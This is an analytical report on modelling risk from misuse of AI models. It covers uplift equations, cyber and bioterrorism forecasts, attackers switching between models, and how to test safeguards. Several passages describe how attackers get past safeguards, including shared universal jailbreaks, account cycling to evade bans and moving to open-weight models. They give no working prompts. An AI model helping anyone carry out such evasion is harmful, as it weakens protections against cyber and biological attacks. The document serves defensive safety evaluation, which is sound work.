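|---|---|---|
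| 1. An attempt can succeed only if it lasts at least two weeks | Fails | Fails if the group's experience lets it work faster |
| 2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | Doubtful, since a new jailbreak could start a rush | Doubtful, since groups respond to profit or orders |
| 3. Each attempt is independent of the others | Fails if people copy a method that works | Fails if a group learns from its own failures |
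| 4. AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | Doubtful, since AI may also multiply the victims | Fails if AI improves the group's choice of target or weapon |
| 5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | Matters less if they need only a few answers | Fails, since skilled people can change their plan |
| 6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more | Fails if they can use many answers at once | Fails if they run automated agents |

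The first assumption excludes much of cybercrime. An analyst who counted only attempts of two weeks or more would assign no risk to the ShinyHunters breach that took only hours. The sixth assumption suits a novice in a laboratory, who has to carry out one set of instructions before asking for the next, but not GTG-1002, whose agents could send each request as soon as they had the result of the last.

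The fifth assumption can make a safeguard look better than it is. If evasion takes long enough, the equation gives people with the protected assistant a lower chance of success than people with no AI, because under this assumption they keep trying to evade the safeguards and never go back to textbooks. Some people may waste their time this way, but a cautious analyst would never let p_post fall below p_none, and would also allow for attackers who switch to another AI model.

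Assuming a fixed number of attempts is probably the most serious simplification, because an assistant that makes success more likely may also lead more people to try. Suppose there are ten attempts a year without AI but 15 once the protected assistant is available. In the first population of the worked example, the expected number of successes then rises from 0.09 to about 0.41 a year. This is an increase of 0.32, compared with 0.185 if attempts had stayed at ten.

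A developer can allow for this by choosing a high value of a, but the effects of several cautious choices multiply. Doubling both a and D quadruples the estimated uplift, even if the success curves stay the same. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

### Models of cyber risk

A later paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), drops the second and fourth assumptions. It lets AI change four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. These factors are multiplied together, so small increases compound. If AI raised each by 20%, the risk would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

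The researchers built nine scenarios, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a leading state, and represented each as a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on the ones that point to it. The first quantity is an AI model's score on tests of hacking skill, which affects the chance of completing each step of the attack. The attack succeeds only if every step does, so if three steps have success rates of 50%, 40% and 50%, the whole attack succeeds 10% of the time.

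The AI available at the time of the study, in late 2025, increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, and none of the four factors was consistently the main cause. This is some evidence against calculating as if AI only saves attackers time, although it comes from judgements, not observed attacks.

Much of the judgement comes from a language model. Nine cybersecurity experts each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five kinds of expert. On the scenario both groups covered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk could be more than ten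 times as large when based on the humans' estimates.

The two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce risk were state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. The method may therefore account for much of the apparent benefit. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

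They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting past the safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. Their results therefore correspond to the unprotected assistant in the uplift model. To estimate what a safeguard achieves, an analyst would have to add an evasion cost and a persistence distribution.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also recommend Bayesian networks, mainly because analysts can use them to combine different kinds of evidence and update the result as more arrives. They work through AI-assisted phishing as a case study but sensibly don't propose a definitive threshold, since a network shows which numbers are missing but can't supply them.

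Some threats are easier to model because they depend on one difficult step. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. They argue that the main obstacle is developing what they call an "elite exploit", which can take control of widely used software without any action by the user. The attackers behind the two most damaging worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, instead used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and another group had leaked in April 2017. Both attacks took place within two months of the leak.

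Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. The median expert gave a 41% chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, about 3.5 times the experts' estimate without that advance. The median superforecaster gave 15%, about three times the superforecasters' estimate without it. These estimates assume an open-weight model with no safeguards. Respondents thought safeguards on a proprietary model would reduce the risk, but mainly by stopping less skilled attackers.

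The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and it took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. The median expert expected AI to reach the imagined ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

An attack on the power grid doesn't depend on one step in the same way. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, and finds no single narrow technical bottleneck. Saving an attacker time on one task would therefore raise the chance of success less than it would for a worm.

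### Breaking risk into parts or asking directly

A comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether such detailed calculations are worth the trouble and argues that asking experts directly how much damage they expect might be more informative. Multiplying separate factors can miss that the number of attacks could jump if a method became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more as their losses grew.

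Halstead and Righetti tried both approaches. When they asked directly about the chance of one very large worm, the answers for a scenario without AI progress were roughly consistent with history. When they asked about the total damage from all worms in a year, the answers implied about ten times as much damage as past attacks would suggest, which they found implausible. Asking directly avoids some of the errors of a detailed model but makes it harder to find out why an answer is implausible.

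Past losses would be a useful check, but nobody knows them accurately. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime in *Global Cybercrime Damages* and found that published figures ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It covers money lost by individuals and businesses, spending on defence and the cost of responding to attacks, but not harder-to-measure losses such as stolen intellectual property.

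If the central estimate is right, AI would only have to increase cybercrime by 20% to add $100 billion a year, which some companies treat as severe harm. Nobody could see an increase of that size directly in the available data. A developer that calculated U wrongly might therefore never find out, which is a serious problem for any uplift estimate in this area.

Experts expect AI to make a noticeable difference to the losses that victims report. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert predicted that losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion, about 52% more, if it progressed rapidly. That difference reflects everything that changes with AI, including better defences, so it doesn't show how much misuse any one model would cause.

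### Forecasts of biological risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models attacks by individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It starts from the number of people who might be capable of such an attack, because there have been so few biological attacks in the past. It multiplies the number of people of each type by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also overcome practical obstacles such as avoiding the police, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an epidemic would follow and the number of deaths.

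Righetti then imagines an AI model that enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. The number of people who could do the work rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises less, from 0.15% to 1.0%, mainly because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

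Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Righetti allows AI to change the number of attempts. In the AI scenario, the share of people outside biology who would make an attempt is twice as high. Righetti reasons that someone who expects to spend a year on a weapon with a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects to need three months and have a 20% chance. This is plausible, and it means a safeguard could prevent harm by discouraging people from starting as well as by slowing them down.

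The number of people who would try is the least certain input. Public records suggest that someone in the United States attempts to use the poison ricin about once every three years, but some experts told Righetti that there are really more than ten attempts a year. There is even less evidence on attempts to cause epidemics, and Righetti compares these with events such as assassination attempts on US presidents. Attempts may also come in waves after heavy media coverage, and a calculation that spreads them evenly over the year would miss this.

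The table compares Righetti's estimates with those of other forecasters and with the estimates for worms. Both estimates for lone attackers assume the same advance in AI, and so do both estimates for worms. The third row assumes AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. None of the estimates includes safeguards.

| Event | Who estimated it | Yearly chance without the advance | Yearly chance with it |
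|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic started by a lone attacker | Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Epidemic started by a lone attacker | Median of 11 reviewers of Righetti's report | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Median of 46 biology and biosecurity experts | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Median cybersecurity expert | About 12% | 41% |
| Worm causing at least $10 billion in damage | Median superforecaster | About 5% | 15% |

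All five estimates rise by a factor of between three and seven. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Righetti's reviewers had read the report and the worm forecasters had read an earlier version of Halstead and Righetti's report. The ranges are also wide, with Righetti's 90% interval for the AI scenario running from 0.15% to about 13%.

The third row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises a 2025 study. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required the most capable models to be proprietary, developers protected them against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. The estimate without AI was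 0.3%, so these measures together would remove almost 90% of the increase.

That is a larger reduction than in the worked example, but the two aren't equivalent, because DNA screening hinders attackers whether or not they use AI and so lowers p_none as well as p_post. A developer therefore can't use the 0.4% to work out how much its own safeguards contribute. The experts also gave their overall judgement without specifying how long attackers would persist or how long a jailbreak would take.

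### How accurate the forecasters have been

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

They then overestimated how much such abilities would help beginners. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result of a trial by the non-profit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had language models from mid-2025, some without their biological safeguards. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three main tasks. The actual figures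 were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists made the largest errors and superforecasters the smallest.

For the uplift model, this trial is more useful than another survey because it measures part of p_none and p_pre at one point in time. At eight weeks, the two curves for these tasks were about the same. But the participants received all the materials they needed and didn't have to hide their work, and the models are now more than a year old. The result is also weak evidence about what would happen after six months, when the most persistent attackers in the worked example gain the most.

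After learning the results, forecasters slightly lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. A fivefold increase in the laboratory success rate would therefore roughly double their original estimate, which suggests that they expect other obstacles, such as the rarity of people who want to cause an epidemic, to limit the harm.

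## What attackers do when a safeguard blocks them

The uplift equations in Clymer and colleagues' example assume that attackers who meet a safeguard keep working on the same AI model. In practice they may persist, move to another model, do the work without AI, or give up. A red team can't show which option attackers will choose, because the developer pays the team to attack one model and the team has no reason to go elsewhere.

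### The next-best option limits the delay

Suppose a project takes an attacker 40 hours with a well-protected model, 60 hours with a weaker model and 200 hours without AI, including the time needed to get past any safeguards. The protected model is still the quickest option because it is more capable, so an attacker who wants to save time will use it.

Now suppose the developer improves its safeguards until the project would take 400 hours instead of 40. A red team would report a tenfold increase, but the attacker can switch to the weaker model and finish in 60 hours, so the improvement has added only 20 hours. Raising the time on the stronger model to 60 hours would have had the same effect.

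The number of people who give up depends on the persistence distribution. Someone willing to spend 50 hours could have finished before the improvement but can't now, while someone willing to spend 100 hours still can. The improvement therefore stops only attackers whose limit is between 40 and 60 hours. A developer that forgot about switching would count everyone with a limit between 40 and 400 hours as stopped.

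The example assumes that attackers know all these times in advance. Real attackers may have to work on a safeguard for a while before they realise how hard it is to bypass. If the attacker spends 30 hours on the protected model before switching, the whole project takes 90 hours, and the safeguard adds 50 hours instead of 20.

### Attackers who choose imperfectly

Game theorists often describe imperfect choices with a *quantal response* rule, under which people usually pick the better options but sometimes pick worse ones. If option i costs c_i hours, the chance that an attacker chooses it is

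P(i) = exp(−λc_i) / Σ exp(−λc_k),

where the sum covers all the options. The parameter λ measures how sensitive attackers are to differences in cost. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows they become almost certain to choose the cheapest option.

With λ = 0.05 per hour, the terms for 40, 60 and 200 hours are e⁻², e⁻³ and e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.135, 0.050 and 0.00005. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of about 73%, 27% and almost 0. The table shows how the shares change as the developer improves the protected model's safeguards.

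| Time with the protected model | Choose the protected model | Choose the weaker model | Work without AI | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 73% | 27% | Almost 0 | 45 hours |
| 80 hours | 27% | 73% | About 0.1% | 65 hours |
| 400 hours | Almost 0 | 99.9% | About 0.1% | 60 hours |

The improvement to 400 hours adds about 15 hours on average, less than the 20 in the first example, because some attackers were already using the weaker model. The average is highest in the middle row, where a quarter of attackers stay with a model that is now the slower choice. This higher average isn't a reason to prefer the weaker safeguard, because those attackers still finish with the more capable model.

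The results depend heavily on λ. At λ = 0.01, 10% of attackers would work without AI from the start, even though it takes them five times as long. The rule also has a known flaw. If a second model appears that is just like the weaker one, the protected model's share falls from 73% to 58%, although attackers have gained no real alternative. This matters for open-weight models, which often circulate in many similar versions. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) notes that more complex rules can relax the assumption behind this flaw but take more computation.

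Rahman and colleagues used the quantal rule to simulate an attacker on a computer network where the defender has placed decoys. They compared defences designed for this attacker with defences designed for a perfectly rational one. The defences designed for the quantal attacker did better in all 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker. Much of the advantage came from cases where two targets were equally attractive to the attacker. The standard theory assumes that the attacker then picks the one the defender would prefer, whereas a quantal attacker picks either with equal probability. A developer could make a similar mistake by assuming that attackers with two equally quick options will use the model that the developer can monitor.

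Experiments with people give the rule some support. *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang and colleagues, 2011) found that defences based on quantal response and on a psychological theory of risk outperformed the leading alternative against human players. But Nguyen, Pita and colleagues report that a later method did significantly better than quantal response, even when researchers had plenty of data on the players. The later method limits the damage from any mistake attackers make, without predicting which mistakes those will be. Developers have little data on how blocked attackers choose, so they should treat any value of λ as an assumption and try several.

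### Why fixed probabilities of attack mislead

Terrorism analysts have faced the same problem. US agencies set priorities for protecting infrastructure by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) objected that assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent opponents can produce ambiguous or mistaken estimates, because opponents adapt to what they know, including what they can see of the defences. Cox recommended working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choosing a defence on that basis.

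The switching example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the developer doesn't know how long the project takes with the weaker model, and considers 30, 60 and 150 hours equally likely. Its own model takes 40 hours, so it estimates a two-thirds chance that the attacker will use it. If the developer treats that probability as fixed, raising its model's time to 400 hours seems to add ⅔ × 360 = 240 hours on average. Working out what the attacker would do in each case gives a much smaller number:

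| Time with the weaker model | Attacker's time before the improvement | Attacker's time after it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours | 0 |
| 60 hours | 40 hours | 60 hours | 20 hours |
| 150 hours | 40 hours | 150 hours | 110 hours |

The average is about 43 hours, so the fixed probability exaggerates the benefit more than fivefold.

This calculation is a very simple case of *adversarial risk analysis*. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) presents the method as an alternative to conventional risk analysis, which can't represent an opponent's strategy, and to game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) explains the steps. The defender assigns probability distributions to the attacker's aims, resources and beliefs, draws one set of values from them, and works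 out what an attacker with those values would do. Repeating the last two steps many times gives a probability for each action, and the defender then chooses the defence with the best expected result. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) describes a version in which the attacker sees the security controls before deciding what to do, so the defender has to repeat the calculation for each set of controls.

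Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty. A developer may not know how an attempt will turn out even if it knows everyone's choices, it may not know what the attacker wants or what resources they have, and it may not know how the attacker makes decisions. The last kind is easy to overlook. An attacker may compare models carefully or just use whichever one a forum recommends.

Attackers can also learn something after the defender has finished the analysis. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example with two attack plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can save 900,000 of them by protecting heavily against one plan, or 800,000 by protecting lightly against both. Since B looks better to the attacker, a conventional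 analysis recommends protecting only against B.

Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and the attacker would then try A. Protecting only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Protecting against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, so the conventional recommendation was wrong.

This kind of research is unusually easy for people who misuse AI, because they can try several models in an evening and see which ones refuse. But better information can also deter attackers. In Brown and Cox's example, attackers who could check both plans would find in 28% of cases that neither would work, and would not attack. Publicising a strong safeguard could deter people in the same way, but only if the alternatives are also poor. Otherwise it gives them a reason to go elsewhere.

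Adversarial risk analysis accounts for attackers' reactions, but it still relies on judgement. Banks and colleagues say the probabilities of the opponent's actions are the hardest part to obtain, and that every way of estimating them takes significant effort. Brown and Cox doubt that a defender can always find a single correct set of probabilities. They recommend considering a range of probabilities and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. That seems the safer approach for a developer with almost no evidence about where blocked attackers go.

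### How far ahead attackers think

The calculations above also depend on how many moves ahead attackers think. Game theorists divide players into levels. A level-0 player doesn't consider the opponent's reasoning. A level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. A level-1 attacker might look for the model easiest to break, assuming its safeguards will stay as they are. A level-2 attacker might keep a jailbreak in reserve because they expect the developer to patch it after its first use. According to Banks and colleagues, experiments suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess.

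Recent cybersecurity experiments don't settle whether this applies to real attackers. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 people defended a simulated network for 40 rounds, but the attacker was a bot. The study assumed that the human defenders reasoned at level 1 and the bot at level 0, so it did not measure how far ahead anyone reasoned.

In the GAMBiT project, skilled volunteers spent two eight-hour days trying to steal data from a simulated company network (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*). Some versions of the network contained cues designed to exploit common biases, such as files with tempting names and ordinary accounts that looked like administrators' accounts. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 41 people who faced these cues with 20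 who didn't. Those who faced the cues got less far into the network, sent a smaller share of their commands to computers on the route to the real targets, and set off more alarms.

This is useful but inconclusive evidence that skilled attackers waste effort. The difference in how far people got was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and the groups took part in different months, with technical improvements in between. In a smaller experiment, *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025), 17 hacking-contest players attacked web applications. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, had no notable effect on whether they continued, but they tended to keep looking for the same type of flaw.

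If blocked users of AI models behave like the volunteers, some will persist with a familiar model longer than a perfectly rational attacker would. But the volunteers had been told which systems to attack and couldn't choose whether to leave for an easier one, which is the choice a developer most needs to understand.

### Evidence on displacement

Attackers blocked by one model can switch to another with weaker safeguards. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models' safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between companies in July 2026. It also varied between areas of misuse, so the easiest model to misuse for a cyberattack may not be the easiest for a chemical weapon. These figures measure the opportunity to switch, not how many attackers do.

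Blocked attackers can also switch to open-weight models. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann estimated in July 2026 that these models were 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models, depending on the ability, though the gap may have changed by December 2026. Of the safeguards that developers build into open-weight models, filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the hardest for users to remove, because the model never learned that material.

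The gap also means that an attacker can wait. Someone who would need 400 hours to get past a closed model's safeguards today may be able to download a similar model within a year. Waiting takes little effort, but it works only for attackers who can delay their plans, which rules out a criminal who wants a payoff within the week.

Switching models can set an attacker back even when both models are equally capable. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that a company may run its model on faster hardware or connect it to better tools. Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves have to supply the hardware and tools or do without them. This could matter a great deal to someone running many automated agents, but hardly at all to someone with a few questions.

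There is little direct evidence on how many blocked AI users move elsewhere. Criminologists have studied the same problem for much longer, because critics often claim that preventing crime in one place only moves it to another. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Crime moved in 26% of the 574 observations that could have revealed displacement. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't target. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

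The 26% is a share of observations, not of criminals, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of blocked attackers will switch. *Appendix A* of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide for police explains that the reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide. AI misuse is likely to involve more displacement than street crime, because a burglar has to travel to a new area and learn its risks, while a blocked user can open another company's website in seconds.

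*DDoS-for-hire* services are a closer comparison. They charge customers to flood a website with traffic until it stops working, and customers can switch between them almost as easily as between AI models. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reviews almost a decade of attempts to suppress these services. In December 2018, police seized 15 web domains and immediately put eight services out of business. Interventions like this reduced activity considerably, but often only briefly, because customers moved to other services. On criminal forums, some users said they had moved, while others said they had stopped or changed their practices.

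A cheaper measure may have worked better. British authorities spent a few thousand pounds on online adverts warning people who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. Demand for attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. The British case suggests a warning can deter casual customers without making the attack harder. A refusal from an AI model might similarly deter some users if it reminds them that the company could be watching.

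### Whether attackers need AI

A safeguard can't add more time to an attacker's project than the AI model was saving. If the project in the first example took 45 hours without AI instead of 200, even perfect safeguards on every model would add only five hours. Estimates of displacement therefore depend on how useful attackers find AI.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers too often treat a model's ability to do something harmful as proof that attackers will use it. They say attackers have more reason to adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them attack many more targets, requires little expertise, or helps them avoid existing defences. Lower costs mainly attract attackers who want money, while ease of use matters most to beginners.

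Phishing seems to meet all four conditions, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found little sign of a surge after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a programme that gave away web domains. Writing the messages was probably not what limited the criminals. Some may not want better writing, since an obviously suspicious message filters out people who are unlikely to fall for the scam.

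Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 practical questions that an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90% of them, but none got much more than half right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate, because this kind of help speeds up familiar work but doesn't let a complete beginner carry out an attack.

That judgement is now out of date for cyberattacks in general. The accounts that Anthropic banned show that many attackers now ask AI for help, and some have handed much of an operation to AI agents. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that such changes were possible. They discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so researchers should test widely to get early warning. They also cite an estimate that AI costs about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both can do.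 An attacker who relies on that saving to reach thousands of victims would lose a great deal by going back to manual work.

Their argument about phishing still holds up better, and Verizon's later finding that phishing had not become more common in breaches supports it. Where something else limits attackers, such as web domains or laboratory materials, restricting it may reduce harm more than further improving the model's safeguards.

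### People who find jailbreaks and people who use them

One person can find a jailbreak that many others use, whereas each attacker described so far has had to get past the safeguards alone. The finder needs skill and patience but may have no wish to hurt anyone, like the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed. Someone who does want to cause harm, but perhaps has no skill with AI, can then use the jailbreak to do something that neither person would have done alone.

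Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. Finding a jailbreak takes 100 hours, and only 20 of them would spend that long. Using somebody else's jailbreak takes two hours, which 700 of them would spend. If a finder publishes a jailbreak, the number of people who can misuse the model rises from 20 to as many as 700, although none of them has become more skilled or more determined. A red team that took 100 hours to find a jailbreak would have measured the finder's time correctly but greatly overestimated the time most users need.

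A quick patch limits how many people can misuse the model. If only a tenth of the other 680 people learn of the jailbreak before the developer fixes it, 88 people can use it instead of 700. After the patch, the 20 capable people can look for another jailbreak, while the other 68 have to either move to another model or wait for someone to publish a new jailbreak.

The division isn't always sharp. Timm and colleagues drew on methods that people share and refine on social media, in forums and in chat groups. They expected exact copies to work less well, because developers patch widely shared methods, but the ideas behind them often remain useful. Some attackers can therefore adapt a method they couldn't have invented. On the models the team managed to break, combinations of methods chosen by experts yielded roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random combinations, so experience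 still makes a large difference.

Sharing also makes attackers' choices less independent. In the quantal response calculation, each attacker chooses separately, and their mistakes partly cancel out. But when someone posts on a popular forum that a particular model is easy to misuse, hundreds of people may move to it in the same week. The model's developer could face a sudden increase in misuse without changing anything.

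### How much one developer's safeguards achieve

Roughly speaking, safeguards on a single model achieve very little against attackers who know the alternatives, aren't in a hurry and don't need the most capable model. In the first example, such an attacker needs 20 more hours when the safeguards are ten times stronger, which a state programme or a patient extremist would hardly notice.

Even a short delay matters to many other attackers. Most of the hobbyists studied by Inie and colleagues spent no more than an afternoon on an attempt, and a criminal with a deadline may choose an easier crime. The evidence from DDoS-for-hire also suggests that some people stop when they could have moved to another service. This evidence doesn't show what share of the most dangerous attackers would stop, and they are probably the least likely to.

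Searching for a weaker model also exposes attackers to more companies. Suppose each company has a 20% chance of noticing someone who tries to misuse its model. A person who tries three companies' models then has a 49% chance of being noticed by at least one (1 − 0.8³), if the chances are independent. Defenders lose this benefit if the person goes straight to an open-weight model. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warn that if open-weight models keep up with closed ones, attackers will have more reason to use them, and developers will see less of what attackers do.

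When an attacker switches to a weaker model, the loss of quality may matter more than the delay. If the attacker has a 10% chance of success with the protected model and a 6% chance with the weaker one, switching reduces the expected harm by 40%, even if it takes no time. Murray and colleagues' scenarios offer some support for this effect. They estimated significantly higher risk from an AI that could do every task in their tests than from the AI available in late 2025. Those estimates are rough, but it would be surprising if better models gave attackers no advantage.

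Developers can also achieve more together than separately. In the first example, strengthening only the protected model adds 20 hours to the attacker's time, and strengthening only the weaker one adds nothing, because the attacker wasn't using it. If both developers raise their models' times to 400 hours, the attacker's quickest option is to work without AI, which takes 200 hours, so the two improvements together add 160 hours. A developer that measured only the effect of its own safeguards would miss most of this benefit and might decide they weren't worthwhile.

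The value of a developer's safeguards therefore depends on which other models attackers can use. Safeguards achieve the least on a model no better than the open-weight models anyone can download, and the most on a model well ahead of the others, at least for the 3 to 12 months before open-weight models catch up.

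## Choosing which safeguards to test

Few developers have time to test every safeguard against every kind of attacker before releasing a model, so they should choose tests based on the attackers they expect. For example, a developer worried mainly about a gang that buys accounts in bulk might learn almost nothing useful from even an excellent test of how well bans work against lone amateurs.

### AISI's five-step process

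The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* recommends five steps and comes with a template of questions for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A developer can turn a rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use.
2. List and describe the safeguards that will protect the released system.
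3. Gather evidence that they work. This can include red-team attacks on single safeguards or the whole system, tests on existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and ideally let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

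The later steps are hard to carry out unless the requirements in the first step name the attackers and the assumptions about them, though AISI only calls this "valuable". No safeguard prevents every user from getting help with a cyberattack, so a developer can't meet a requirement to do that. It could test a narrower requirement, for example that a group of five criminals with $1 million and one week should get working help with extortion in no more than one attempt in 20. The developer would then know how long to give the testers, how much they may spend and what counts as failure. Outsiders would also know what the developer hasn't promised, such as protection from a group that has a month.

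### Two attackers and five safeguards

Zhang describes a graduate researcher who works alone for months on less than $1,000, and a criminal group with five members, plenty of money and a week to work. The table shows how five common safeguards would probably affect them. The entries are inferences from the two profiles, since nobody has tested these safeguards against such people.

| Safeguard | Graduate researcher | Criminal group | What a test must measure |
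|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Slows them, but they have months and their questions resemble ordinary microbiology | Could stop them if it costs several of their seven days | Days until the first useful answer, using advanced questions for the researcher and dual-use ones for the group |
| Classifiers | Stop them only if they recognise specialised planning questions | Stop open requests for extortion tools but may pass research on a target | The share of each attacker's likely requests that the classifiers catch, and false alarms among microbiologists and security professionals |
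| Identity checks with account bans | Probably stop them, since they have one identity and little money | Hardly delay them, since they can buy accounts | The time and money each would need for a new account |
| Vulnerability patching | Costs them time again and again over several months | Stops them only if the patch arrives within a day or two | The time lost to each patch for the researcher, and the hours from first use to patch for the group |
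| Monitoring across sessions | Could stop them, since months of related questions form a pattern | Could stop them if the monitor quickly links several people's accounts | Detection of a few requests a week over months for the researcher, and hours until detection for the group |

Bans and monitoring have the best chance of stopping the researcher, and refusals and classifiers have the best chance of stopping the group. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a user who keeps making suspicious requests faces a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. Somebody with a university post might fear the report more than the loss of the account. The group has less to fear from a report or a ban. Google Cloud has described attackers who register accounts automatically and cycle through them, so testers who try to open a second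 account by hand would overestimate how long a ban delays a well-equipped group.

The length of a test matters too. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that Anthropic keeps queries to its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse. Those records would cover the criminal group's whole project but only part of the researcher's. A one-week test of monitoring could therefore be adequate for the group but provide very little evidence about how well monitoring works against the researcher.

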